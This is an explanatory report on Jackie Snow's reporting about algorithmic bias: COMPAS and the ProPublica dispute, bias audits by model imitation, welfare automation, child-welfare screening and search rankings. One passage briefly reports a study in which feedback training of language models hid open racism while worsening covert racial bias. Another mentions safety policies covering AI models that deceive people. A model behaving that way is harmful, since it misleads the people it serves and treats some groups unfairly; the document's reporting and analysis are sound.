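# Jackie Snow's reporting on algorithmic bias and fairness in AI systems

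## What has Jackie Snow reported about bias in AI?

Jackie Snow is a technology and science journalist who was associate editor for artificial intelligence at MIT Technology Review around 2017 and 2018. Most of Snow's known writing on algorithmic bias dates from those years. Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how an automated system treats groups of people that unfairly disadvantage some of them. Five short articles between November 2017 and February 2018 covered this bias in courts, lending, welfare, search engines and AI research itself. Most of them focus on one researcher or paper, and their strongest claims usually come from the person Snow was writing about.

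### Career and outlets

Snow came to the subject from general technology reporting. WNYC, the New York public radio station, lists seven items between October 2014 and September 2015 in which Snow appears, but doesn't say in what role. Their topics include would-be space tourists, a teenager's phone habits, online shopping and an experiment in which 130 people became very bored. The last, from 30 September 2015, is about Google software that labelled a Black woman a gorilla.

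Snow also wrote about science. Hakai Magazine, which covers coasts and oceans, lists ten of her articles from June 2015 to August 2020, the longest about 850 words. The five articles on bias came out during a gap in that list, between September 2017 and August 2019.

In a staff profile for Technology Review, Snow mentions an earlier job at Fast Company and pieces for the New York Times, National Geographic and the Wall Street Journal. The profile describes the job as covering where AI is, where it is going and "what's wrong with the hype around the technology", in stories that avoid the word "Terminator". Bias fits that brief well because courts and banks already use computer-generated scores, and the usual hype about them, that a computer is more impartial than a person, can be checked.

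### How bias gets into a system

A machine-learning system works out its own rules from training data, which are past examples with known outcomes, instead of following rules written by a programmer. It guesses the outcome of each example, repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors, and then applies the result to new cases. Developers may therefore not notice that a program has learned a prejudice, according to Science News' *Machines are getting schooled on fairness*.

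Quartz's *AI is the future of hiring* (there is no sign that Snow wrote it) describes an experiment in which recruiters preferred résumés with white-sounding names to equally good ones with Black-sounding names. It then raises the question of what would happen if an algorithm acquired the same preference.

Suppose a company has files on 200 past applicants, all equally qualified. Half live in the north of a city, where most people are white, and half in the south, where most people are Black. The recruiters hired 30 northerners and 15 southerners. A program trained on these files to predict whom the recruiters would hire will estimate a 30% chance for applicants from the north and 15% for those from the south.

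Deleting every name and every mention of race beforehand doesn't help the company, because the address is a proxy, meaning permitted information that correlates with protected information. The earliest of the five articles, MIT Technology Review's *New Research Aims to Solve the Problem of AI Bias* (2017), describes the same mechanism in bail and loan decisions. The law typically bars the use of race in these decisions, but an algorithm can use education or home address instead.

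The program can also be more biased than the recruiters were. If the company interviews only the highest scorers, and applicants differ only in their address, northerners fill the interview places first, so a two-to-one preference for them becomes close to exclusion for everyone else.

Dialect can be a proxy for race, and a much subtler one than an address. Abeba Birhane, who wrote the entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cites a 2024 study in which Hofmann and colleagues tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The models made old racist associations about African Americans from dialect alone. Training on human feedback, which developers had hoped would remove the bias, hid the open racism and made the covert racism worse.

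A different problem arises when the training data include few examples of some group. Suppose the data cover 190 northerners and ten southerners, and the program misjudges ten of the northerners and four of the southerners. Its maker can advertise 93% accuracy, with 14 errors in 200, even though the program misjudges 40% of southerners. Ordinary training tends to produce this result because it counts all errors equally. Cutting the northern error rate by one percentage point prevents about two mistakes, while the same cut for southerners prevents a tenth of one.

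In February 2018, researchers from MIT and Stanford reported tests of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI facial recognition works better for white skin* (2018), the programs' error rates never exceeded 0.8% for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were above 20% in one program and 34% in the other two. A single accuracy figure for everyone would have hidden most of that difference.

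Bias can enter even earlier, through the choice of what to predict. The imaginary company wants good employees, but its program predicts whom the recruiters would have picked. Predicting job performance instead would help only partly, because the company has performance records only for the 45 people it hired, not the 155 it turned away, and its managers' reviews may also be biased.

The same difficulty affects COMPAS, a commercial risk score that the firm Northpointe (now Equivant) sold to US courts to predict how likely a defendant is to reoffend. But courts and police have records of arrests, not of crimes, and Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* argues that police are more likely to arrest Black men than white men for the same crimes. Retraining the system on new arrest data would therefore preserve the bias. Checking its predictions against later arrests would not expose the problem,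 because the same policing shapes both the predictions and the arrests.

The black-box article opens by explaining that AI is only as good as the data it learns from, which is right but incomplete. Birhane lists the idea that data are the only cause of bias among the field's "perpetual myths", and also points to the choice of model, how training counts errors and how developers test the result. In the hiring example, the skewed files came from the recruiters, but the rest of the bias came from the company's decisions about what to predict and how to turn scores into interviews.

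Hiring software has since become common enough for researchers to study at scale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reported on a study by researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities. It found that more than one in four applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to trigger federal discrimination scrutiny. One yardstick that US agencies use is the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. The imaginary company falls well below that threshold, since its 15% rate for one group is half the 30% rate for the other. The study's figure counts applications to positions with such disparities, not people whom an algorithm wrongly rejected.

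### The five articles

All five appeared in Technology Review.

- **7 November 2017.** The black-box article covers an attempt by Sarah Tan, then at Microsoft, and colleagues to find bias in two risk scores, one of them COMPAS, by building models that imitate them.
- **9 January 2018.** Snow (2018), in *The AI World Will Listen to These Women in 2018*, introduced three new AI policy and advocacy groups with women at their head.
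- **26 January 2018.** An article on the political scientist Virginia Eubanks looks at what automated decisions do to poor Americans who depend on public services.
- **14 February 2018.** MIT Technology Review's *We’re in a diversity crisis* (2018) is an interview with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist at Microsoft and cofounder of the group Black in AI.
- **February 2018.** An article on Safiya Umoja Noble, excerpted in beSpacific's *Bias already exists in search engine results*, presents Noble's argument that search engines are less neutral than Google suggests.

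The evidence that Snow wrote these articles is uneven, because MIT Technology Review's stored pages often leave out the author's name. Two of the publication's topic pages, one of them in its AI coverage, credit Snow with the January article on women in AI. The other four articles lack that confirmation. The black-box article has the name "Siobhan Gallagher" beneath its date, but this is probably a picture credit, because the Gebru interview has "courtesy of timnit gebru" in the same position and the women in AI article has its photograph credit there. The Gebru page doesn't name the interviewer.

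A blog that reposted the women in AI article on 10 January 2018 called Snow the magazine's associate editor for AI. Snow therefore held that job midway through the run of articles and probably wrote the other four, though this doesn't prove it. The list may also be incomplete, because Snow has written for many other outlets.

The amount of Snow's own commentary varies considerably between articles. The Gebru article is a short introduction followed by questions and answers, so nearly every judgement in it is Gebru's. The black-box article is a news report that opens in Snow's own words, including the remark that people end up "baking our all-too-human biases into algorithms". Its findings come from Tan and colleagues, and Brendan O'Connor, an outside academic at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, comments on the method.

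### From ProPublica to the first fairness conference

Scholars had worked on the subject for decades by then. Birhane's history goes back to the early years of computing and includes a 1996 classification by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who sorted bias in computer systems by origin. Some bias comes from existing social practice, like the recruiters' preference for northerners, some comes from technical constraints, and some appears only once people use the system.

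In the 2010s, outsiders began to examine products already in use, and newspapers paid attention. In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation that found COMPAS biased against Black defendants. Snow had appeared in the WNYC item on Google's image labels eight months earlier, so her interest in the subject predates both her AI job and the wave of coverage that ProPublica set off.

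By late 2017, the debate had turned to what governments should do. On 5 November, Sample (2017) wrote in the Guardian article *Computer Says No* that AI Now, a research institute at New York University, had urged public agencies in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education to ban black-box AI. A black box is a system whose workings outsiders cannot examine, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Technology Review's article on testing such systems came out two days later. While AI Now wanted agencies to stop using black boxes, Tan and colleagues were trying to learn something about them without the owner's help. In January, Snow included AI Now among the three groups in the article on women in AI.

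The run ended in the same month as the first stand-alone conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. Until then, researchers had met mostly in workshops attached to conferences on machine learning or language processing, Gebru said in the interview. Gebru, who was on the steering committee, wanted a separate event because machine-learning specialists could not solve the problem without lawyers, doctors and others who know where bias might arise.

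The programme included Gebru and Joy Buolamwini's study of face-analysis software. Birhane now ranks it with ProPublica's investigation among the early audits that gave rise to a whole line of research. An audit tests a system's results for errors or unequal treatment. The interview did not cover this study, but instead included questions about Gebru's earlier research, which used Google Street View images to study populations. These articles were so early that Snow's magazine interviewed Gebru days before the work that made her widely known was presented.

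### Later work

By 2025 Snow was writing mainly for Quartz, a business news site, on a much wider range of subjects. QOSHE, a site that collects columnists' work, lists about fifty of her items from January to June 2025, including a few near-duplicates. They cover the World Economic Forum in Davos, tariffs, airports, housing and supersonic flight. Plenty are about AI, on subjects such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, whether AI is a bubble, robots, and the electricity that data centres need, but no title mentions bias or fairness.

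Two titles from 2025 are close to Snow's earlier concern with what companies claim about their systems. Fast Company published "This watchdog is tracking how AI firms are quietly backing off their safety pledges" on 26 March, and a Quartz article on 20 June argued that technology companies were dropping safety policies to win Pentagon contracts.

Safety pledges are voluntary promises by AI developers, for example to assess a model for dangerous abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, is one organisation that monitors them, though it may not be the watchdog in Snow's title. Its February 2025 report found that companies had fallen short of commitments they made at an international summit in Seoul. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the report also found some strengths. Many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic,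 had policies that addressed misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks, as well as models that act on their own or deceive people. These harms are quite different from a biased loan score. A watchdog can compare a company's published promises with its later policies, whereas someone looking for bias has to test the system's results group by group.

The retreat in Snow's headline continued. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that the evaluators accused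 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments.

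## How can outsiders test a secret risk score for bias?

The November 2017 MIT Technology Review article on black-box algorithms described one way to test a secret score for bias. Researchers build a readable copy of the score, then compare the copy with what the people it scored went on to do. The article presented this as a way to mitigate bias, and its headline referred to solving the problem. However, *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) offered a method for finding bias, not for removing it.

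### Copying the black box

A risk score is a number that predicts how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend or default on a loan. Outsiders could try to work out its formula, but they would need all the information the company used, which they rarely have. They could also ignore the score and look for unequal treatment in the outcomes, but they would have to know in advance which variable to suspect.

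Tan and colleagues proposed a three-step method that needs only a set of records showing each person's score and what the person later did.

1. Train a readable model to predict the black box's scores. This is the imitation model, and it never sees what anyone did later.
2. Train a model of the same kind, on the same people and the same variables, to predict what they did. This is the outcome model, and it never sees the scores.
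3. Compare what each variable contributes in the imitation model with what it contributes in the outcome model.

"Readable" has an exact meaning here. Both are generalized additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each variable:

prediction = baseline + h₁(age) + h₂(prior offences) + h₃(race) + …

Each h is a curve that the program learns from the records. Anyone can plot the curve for age and see how much being 19 instead of 40 adds to the prediction. In an ordinary linear model, every curve has to be a straight line. More complex models, such as neural networks, don't have that restriction, but they mix the variables together so much that nobody can see how much each one contributes.

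Suppose being Black adds 0.5 to the imitation model's prediction and 0.2 to the outcome model's, on a common scale. The score then rates Black defendants as riskier than their later records justify, given everything else in the data. Such a gap could be due to chance, so the researchers trained both models repeatedly on random subsets of the records. They counted a gap as bias only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

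The researchers deliberately include race in both models, even though COMPAS doesn't use it. If they left race out, its influence would spread across its proxies, where it is much harder to see.

The outcome model is not a neutral standard, though. For COMPAS, it is trained on arrests, which reflect policing as well as crime, so comparing the score with it detects only the bias that the score adds to any already in the arrest data.

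### Results for loans and defendants

LendingClub, a company that arranged loans between individuals, publishes data on the loans it finances. Tan and colleagues studied 42,506 loans from 2007 to 2011, which were old enough that every borrower had either repaid or defaulted. The imitation model's curves for annual income and loan purpose were almost flat, although both variables helped to predict default. Loans for small businesses were the riskiest and loans for weddings the safest. The researchers concluded that LendingClub's model probably did not use either variable, and suspected that the company left out income because applicants report it themselves and can lie.

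The paper doesn't discuss another possible explanation. The imitation model's inputs also included each loan's interest rate, which a lender normally sets after estimating the risk. The rate may therefore already reflect income and purpose. If so, adding either variable would improve the imitation model little, even if LendingClub's own model relied on both. The curve for interest rate was twice as steep in the imitation model as in the outcome model, which fits this explanation.

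The LendingClub findings in the article concern what the lender overlooked rather than bias itself. They don't show that any group of borrowers got worse grades than it deserved.

The COMPAS analysis used records on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, from ProPublica's 2016 investigation. The six variables were age, race, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and length of prison stay. COMPAS appeared to rate Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than their later records warranted. It also seemed to overstate the risk for women and understate it for 18- and 19-year-olds, who were among the riskiest of all in the outcome model. The two models gave largely similar results for prior offences. The findings on age and sex show the method's value, since nobody had to suspect those biases beforehand.

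MIT Technology Review noted that the method "agreed with ProPublica's findings" on COMPAS. This agreement is limited support because the researchers had used ProPublica's data. Reanalyzing the same data can catch mistakes in the original analysis but not flaws in the data.

The article also raised the objection that an imitation is not the original. The objection is weaker when the imitation is more accurate, and the paper gave accuracy figures that the article left out. For LendingClub's seven grades, the imitation model was typically off by a quarter of a grade and explained about 97% of the variation. For COMPAS, it was typically off by two points on a ten-point scale and explained only about half of the variation. A more complex type of model did no better, which suggests that the researchers were missing information. They had six variables, while COMPAS draws on a 137-item questionnaire.

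Brendan O'Connor, the outside academic in the article, said that approximation is a reasonable way to gain insight when a company won't explain its system. That is a good reason to build the imitation, but it doesn't establish how far to trust a particular curve, especially when half of the variation is unexplained.

*Distill-and-Compare*, a later, retitled version of the 2017 paper, added a test for missing variables. Such a test works because a missing variable affects the errors of both models. Suppose COMPAS uses drug history and the outsiders' records lack it. Defendants with a serious drug problem will get higher scores than the imitation model predicts. If drug problems predict reoffending, these defendants will also reoffend more often than the outcome model predicts. Errors that rise and fall together therefore suggest that a variable is missing. The test indicated that at least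 one important variable was probably missing from ProPublica's data.

### Who the defendants were

The article wrongly states that the people in the COMPAS data "were sentenced with help from COMPAS". ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that Broward County does not use risk scores in sentencing and that judges there receive them at pretrial release hearings. Its companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains that reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people and discarded those from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) likewise describes the defendants as people arrested in 2013 or 2014 and then scored.

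The mistake is easy to understand because ProPublica also described defendants in Wisconsin, where judges do see COMPAS scores at sentencing. One, Paul Zilly, had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge looked at Zilly's scores and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, the judge cut this to 18 months, roughly what he thought he would have given without COMPAS.

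In Broward County, by contrast, a wrong score could keep someone in jail before trial, but it didn't lengthen their sentence. The effect on release is also uncertain. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of these hearings, told ProPublica that he hadn't relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. Defendants with higher scores did spend slightly longer in jail before trial, but they may also have been poorer and less able to pay bond.

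### ProPublica against Northpointe

ProPublica based its best-known figures on 7,214 defendants, whom it followed for two years, counting a new arrest as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated everyone with a 5 or above, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
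| Of these, marked higher risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, marked low risk | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Marked higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica's case rests mainly on the false positive rate in the second row, which is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom COMPAS had rated as high risk. This rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. White defendants benefited from the opposite error, since COMPAS had rated nearly half of those who reoffended as low risk.

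Northpointe based its defense on the last row. In a 37-page critique, the company argued that COMPAS is unbiased because roughly 60% of the people labeled higher risk reoffend, whatever their race. According to ProPublica, Northpointe called the difference in error rates a "natural consequence" of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores. It also objected that treating medium scores as higher risk had inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that counting only the high scores makes the disparity worse. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher risk.

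ProPublica misstated its own figures twice in these replies. In one, it described 45% and 23% as the shares of *higher-risk* defendants whom COMPAS had misjudged. Those shares are 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so the share is higher for white defendants. In the other, it claimed that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but the table shows 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. Neither error affects the false positive rates, but both show how easily people confuse the two ways of counting.

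Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel had no stake in COMPAS, but like Northpointe they criticized ProPublica's statistics and denied that it had shown the score to be biased. Lowenkamp was not a complete outsider, since he worked for the office that administers the federal courts, whose probation officers use their own risk score.

This dispute was more than a year old when the black-box article came out. The article reported ProPublica's evidence of bias and Northpointe's statement that COMPAS does not use race, but it left out the company's serious statistical defence.

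### Why both sides had correct figures

Suppose ahypothetical score rates two groups of 1,000 defendants. In one group 50% will reoffend, and in the other 30%. In both groups, the score marks 60% of the reoffenders as high risk, and 60% of the people it marks go on to reoffend, so it works equally well for both in these two respects.

The 50% group has 500 reoffenders, and the score marks 300 of them. Those 300 must be 60% of everyone marked, so the score marks 500 people in all, 200 of whom will not reoffend. The group has 500 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200 in 500, or 40%.

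In the 30% group, 300 people will reoffend and 700 will not. The score marks 300 people in all, of whom 180 will reoffend and 120 will not. The false positive rate is therefore 120 in 700, or about 17%.

Nobody has treated the groups differently, and yet a person who will stay out of trouble is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label in the 50% group. The same arithmetic works for any numbers:

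false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of marked people who reoffend, and t is the share of reoffenders whom the score marks. If two groups have the same v and t but different p, their false positive rates must differ. Lowering the 50% group's false positive rate to 17% while keeping v at 60% would mean marking only about 26% of that group's reoffenders.

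Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related one for scores with many levels, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their three conditions are that a given score means the same probability of reoffending in each group, that reoffenders' average score is the same in each group, and that non-reoffenders' average score is too. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly. Human judges face the same problem because, as an article from Boston University points out, any imperfect predictor fails one side's test or the other's.

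In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones reoffended, which forces some gap in the error rates if the labels are to mean the same thing for both groups. But COMPAS also marked 72% of the Black reoffenders as higher risk, and only 52% of the white ones. If it had marked 72% of the white reoffenders too, and 59% of the white defendants it marked had still reoffended, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 32% for white defendants, not 23%. So a good part of the gap came from how COMPAS spread its labels. Using a different cut-off for each group could have changed that, but Black and white defendants with the same score would then have been treated differently.

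The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence but biased from a defendant's. A judge wants to know how likely someone with a given label is to reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the chance of being labeled high risk anyway. Further analysis of the data can't settle which of these concerns should come first.

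### The argument over age

ProPublica also had evidence that didn't depend on error rates. Using a regression that controlled for age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending, it found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that this finding was invalid because the regression handled age wrongly.

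Northpointe's user guide gives a formula in which the score falls by a fixed amount with each year of age. To check it, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest-scoring defendants at each age, most of whom had no earlier record. If the formula were right, these scores would fall along a straight line, but the decline slowed with age. On the underlying scale from which Northpointe derives the 1-to-10 score, each extra year lowered the score by 0.056 up to about age 33, 0.032 from there to 50, and 0.021 after that.

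The researchers then subtracted this age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score with and without each defendant's race. Including race barely improved the predictions. In one type of model, it reduced the typical error from 0.533 to 0.524. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

The regression that ProPublica published sorts defendants into three age brackets (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). Rudin and colleagues were therefore wrong to accuse the reporters, in an earlier version of their criticism, of assuming a linear effect of age. A weaker form of the objection still holds. The middle bracket spans two decades, and if Black defendants within it were younger on average, the regression could attribute part of the effect of age to race.

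Rudin and colleagues also criticised the imitation model of Tan and colleagues by name. They thought it was probably the right type of model but had too few variables. If age is correlated with questionnaire answers that the researchers never saw, the imitation model attributes the influence of those answers to age. The curve for race could be wrong for the same reason. This objection repeats the one in the 2017 article but adds an explanation of how the error could arise, and it is much harder to answer than O'Connor's reply suggests.

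None of this changes the false positive rates, which come from simple counting. For those rates, Rudin and colleagues argued instead that a score based only on a defendant's age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Younger people reoffend more, and race and age are correlated among the Broward defendants. Whether that clears COMPAS is debatable. One could equally say that relying heavily on age puts Black defendants at a disadvantage, whatever the intention.

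Rudin and colleagues preferred to replace the secret formula with a public one rather than keep arguing about it. They cite research in which simple models using age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as black-box models did. A follow-up paper, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), gives an example short enough to memorise. This model predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

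A public formula also lets people find clerical errors. Rudin and colleagues point out that with more than 100 questions per defendant, an error rate of 1% could put several wrong answers on almost every form. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake, but couldn't show that it had changed his score, because he had no access to the calculation.

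According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe replied in 2020 that the formula in its guide was an informal description, which suggests that the researchers were right about the bent line. The company also pointed out that every agency using COMPAS can already see the variables and the scoring process. That claim doesn't cover defendants, and Wisconsin's courts receive a notice that the method is proprietary. The researchers reported one real concession, that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent.

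Unless a company publishes its formula, outsiders testing a court risk score in 2026 still depend on the kind of records ProPublica gathered a decade ago. ProPublica got the scores and arrest records through Florida's open-records law, but did not get the completed questionnaires. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 items on work, education and drug use that feed into the general COMPAS score.

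## What harm did Snow's sources find in welfare systems, search engines and image labelling?

The harms in Snow's other stories are harder to measure than those of risk scores, because welfare offices, search engines and photo apps rarely leave a record of predictions that outsiders can later check. The harms also have different causes. Indiana's welfare computers applied rigid rules to people's paperwork, and Los Angeles ranked homeless people with a points system that counted jail as housing. A child-welfare model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicted the wrong thing. Businesses competing for attention shaped Google's search results, and Google's photo software was probably trained on too few pictures of Black people. Only the child-welfare model and the photo software failed in ways specific to machine learning.

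### The poor as a testing ground

Technology Review's January 2018 article on Virginia Eubanks reported her argument that poor people are the testing ground for new technology. Eubanks (2018) based this argument in *Automating Inequality* on examples from Indiana, Los Angeles and Allegheny County. She told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication and radio show, that governments try these tools in "low-rights environments", where people already expect to give up privacy for food or housing. She predicted that the tools would then spread to programmes that the middle class relies on, such as Social Security and Medicare.

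Eubanks calls the result a "digital poorhouse", after the 19th-century institutions that housed the destitute. In a talk reported by Harvard Law School, she said the poorhouse made public aid depend on a moral diagnosis of who deserved help. In her view, software now makes that diagnosis faster.

She began her research with families who felt targeted, not with administrators or developers. This approach revealed harms that accuracy figures would not, but it can't show how common they are. The three cases support the claim that governments experiment on the poor. It is less clear that the poor are usually the first to be experimented on, since lenders such as LendingClub were already scoring ordinary borrowers.

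### Indiana's missing paperwork

In late 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, signed a ten-year contract with IBM and other companies to automate and privatise decisions about who qualified for welfare. Published figures for the contract's value range from $1.16 billion to $1.4 billion. Daniels promised to save $500 million in administration and another $500 million by finding fraud and ineligible claims.

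Until then, each caseworker in a local office had looked after a set of families. Now people applied online or through regional call centres, about 1,500 state employees moved to private jobs, and a computer queued tasks for whoever was free. Nobody was responsible for a whole case any more. Eubanks described the effects in Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*. The state had not digitised decades of paperwork, so people had to send in all their documents again. Nearly half of low-income families had no internet access. The software couldn't distinguish an honest mistake from a clerical error or an attempt at fraud.

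The ACLU, the civil liberties group whose Indiana branch challenged the denials in court, said that the state could demand 20 to 30 documents and would reject an application if one was missing. Under such a rule, even a low error rate per document leads to many rejections. Suppose an applicant needs 25 documents, and each has a 98% chance of arriving and passing inspection. The chance that all 25 do so is 0.98 to the 25th power, or about 60%, so about 40% of honest applicants would lose their benefits.

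The rejection letters cited a failure to cooperate but didn't identify the missing document. In 2012 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the letters explained too little, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012). The court still allowed the state to refuse food stamps to applicants who did not cooperate.

Eubanks counted one million denials in three years, about 350,000 (54%) more than in the previous three. The figure doesn't show how many of those denied were eligible. A recession also began in this period, and a rise in applications would have produced more denials under any system. Inside INdiana Business' *Supreme Court Rules For State Over IBM* reported that IBM blamed the downturn and the 2008 floods for some of its difficulties. The company also said it had worked hard to turn around a welfare system that the governor had described as one of the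 worst in the country.

Daniels cancelled the contract in 2009, and both sides sued. Law360 (2012) reported that the first judge ruled for IBM but blamed both "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition." Higher courts reversed the decision on the contract. IBM ended up owing Indiana $128 million in damages, less $49.5 million that the state owed IBM, according to Justia's *International Business Machines Corp. v. State*.

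The Indiana Lawyer's *IBM awarded post-judgment interest to 2017 in long-running dispute* described the replacement as a "hybrid" that combined the call centre with face-to-face service. The trouble with documents continued long after the IBM system had gone. Indiana Public Media's *The human cost of fighting fraud, ending emergency Medicaid* (2026) reported that 36% to 40% of the Medicaid cases up for renewal the previous autumn were denied for procedural reasons, while under 9% of people were actually ineligible. A clerk with a checklist could apply the same harsh rule, but automation removed the caseworker who might have phoned the family and asked for the missing page.

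Some people who are wrongly denied benefits never apply again, and statistics on denials miss them. Lindsey Kidwell, whom Eubanks interviewed for the book, lost Medicaid during the automation, fought to regain it and later left benefits altogether. After a divorce she probably qualified again, but she refused to apply because the first experience had been so bad.

### Ranking homeless people in Los Angeles

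The Coordinated Entry System, which Eubanks dates to 2013, scores homeless people's vulnerability from their answers to a survey. Housing agencies use the scores to decide whom to help first. The system's promoters called it the Match.com of homeless services. At the time of the Wharton interview, Los Angeles had about 58,000 homeless people, three-quarters of whom had no shelter.

The survey asks whether people have unprotected sex, carry drugs for money, have an open warrant or have thought about harming themselves or others. Eubanks said that 168 agencies could see the answers and that the police could get some of the information with a spoken request and no warrant. The people she interviewed felt they had to incriminate themselves for "a slightly better lottery number". Even if the ranking is perfectly accurate, someone who admits to an open warrant and gets no home is worse off than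 before.

The system also counted jail as housing, so time in jail could lower a person's score and push them further down the list for housing. People who live outdoors can be arrested for things that are legal at home, such as drinking a beer, and the risk grows the longer they wait for housing. Officials chose this definition of housing and could change it, since it wasn't something a machine had learned from data.

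The designers of all three systems told Eubanks that they were doing triage because need far exceeded resources. She replied that the shortage is itself a political decision. A better ranking changes who gets the next flat but doesn't add any homes. The designers still have a point, since somebody has to choose while homes are scarce, and caseworkers choosing by instinct could be biased too. A more direct reason for concern about the housing ranking came in 2023, when Colin Lecher and Maddy Varner of The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, reported that Black and Latino people received lower priority scores than white people.

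### Predicting foster care in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, a statistical model draws on records from jails, mental health services, schools, welfare offices and other public bodies. It produces a score meant to help the call screener decide whether to send an investigator.

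The designers, led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan, wanted to predict serious harm to children. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare to train a model on, so they used a stand-in: whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years of an investigation. Eubanks accepts that they did this out of necessity. But the model then predicts what officials will do, not what parents will do, and if officials remove children from some families too readily, it will predict more removals from families like them. COMPAS has a similar weakness because it relies on arrests. Foster placement isn't a measure of abuse, though it is arguably a better measure than arrest because it involves the legal system as well as the agency.

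The records also cover poor parents more fully than wealthy ones. The county has a record when a parent with an addiction uses a public clinic, but not when the parent pays a private doctor. Eubanks says the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". Families told her they feared being wrongly flagged in this way, while the call screeners worried more that the tool would miss a child in danger.

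Her most useful evidence is about the source of racial disparity. People in the county reported Black families about three times as often as white ones. A 2010 study found that screeners sent 69% of reports about Black and biracial children for investigation, and 65% of those about white children. At those rates, if there were 300 reports about a group of Black families and 100 about an equally large group of white families, screeners would order 207 investigations of the first group and 65 of the second. If they investigated 65% of the reports about each group, the first number would fall only to 195. Nearly all of the disparity comes from the callers, so even a perfectly fair screening tool could remove very little of it.

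Eubanks warned that limiting the screeners' discretion might make matters worse, because they can overrule a prejudiced caller. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a 2022 paper by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, supports her warning with four years of screening data. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. County officials told the Associated Press that workers can always override the tool, and called the research hypothetical. Their answer is reasonable as an account of how the county uses the tool, but it also implies that much of the fairness comes from the workers.

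### What Google showed for "black girls"

Technology Review's February 2018 article on Safiya Umoja Noble traced her book to a Google search. A friend had mentioned what came up for "black girls", and the first page of results was almost entirely pornography, according to Digital Trends. Much of Noble's argument comes from her earlier work in advertising, where she and her colleagues discussed "how to game Google for our clients".

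Search engines rank pages using signals such as how many other sites link to them, and a business can improve many of these signals by spending money. Pornography companies have a strong financial reason to do this for a phrase like "black girls", while a youth club for Black girls has neither the money nor much reason to try. As a result, pornography ends up dominating the results for the phrase, even though the same ranking rule applies to both.

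Noble (2018), in *Algorithms of Oppression*, discusses an advertising campaign that used Google results to reveal sexist attitudes. The campaign troubled her because it blamed only users and not the search engine. She has a good case, because Google decides which signals count, including popularity, and how heavily. The usual defence, that search merely reflects what people look for, leaves out those decisions.

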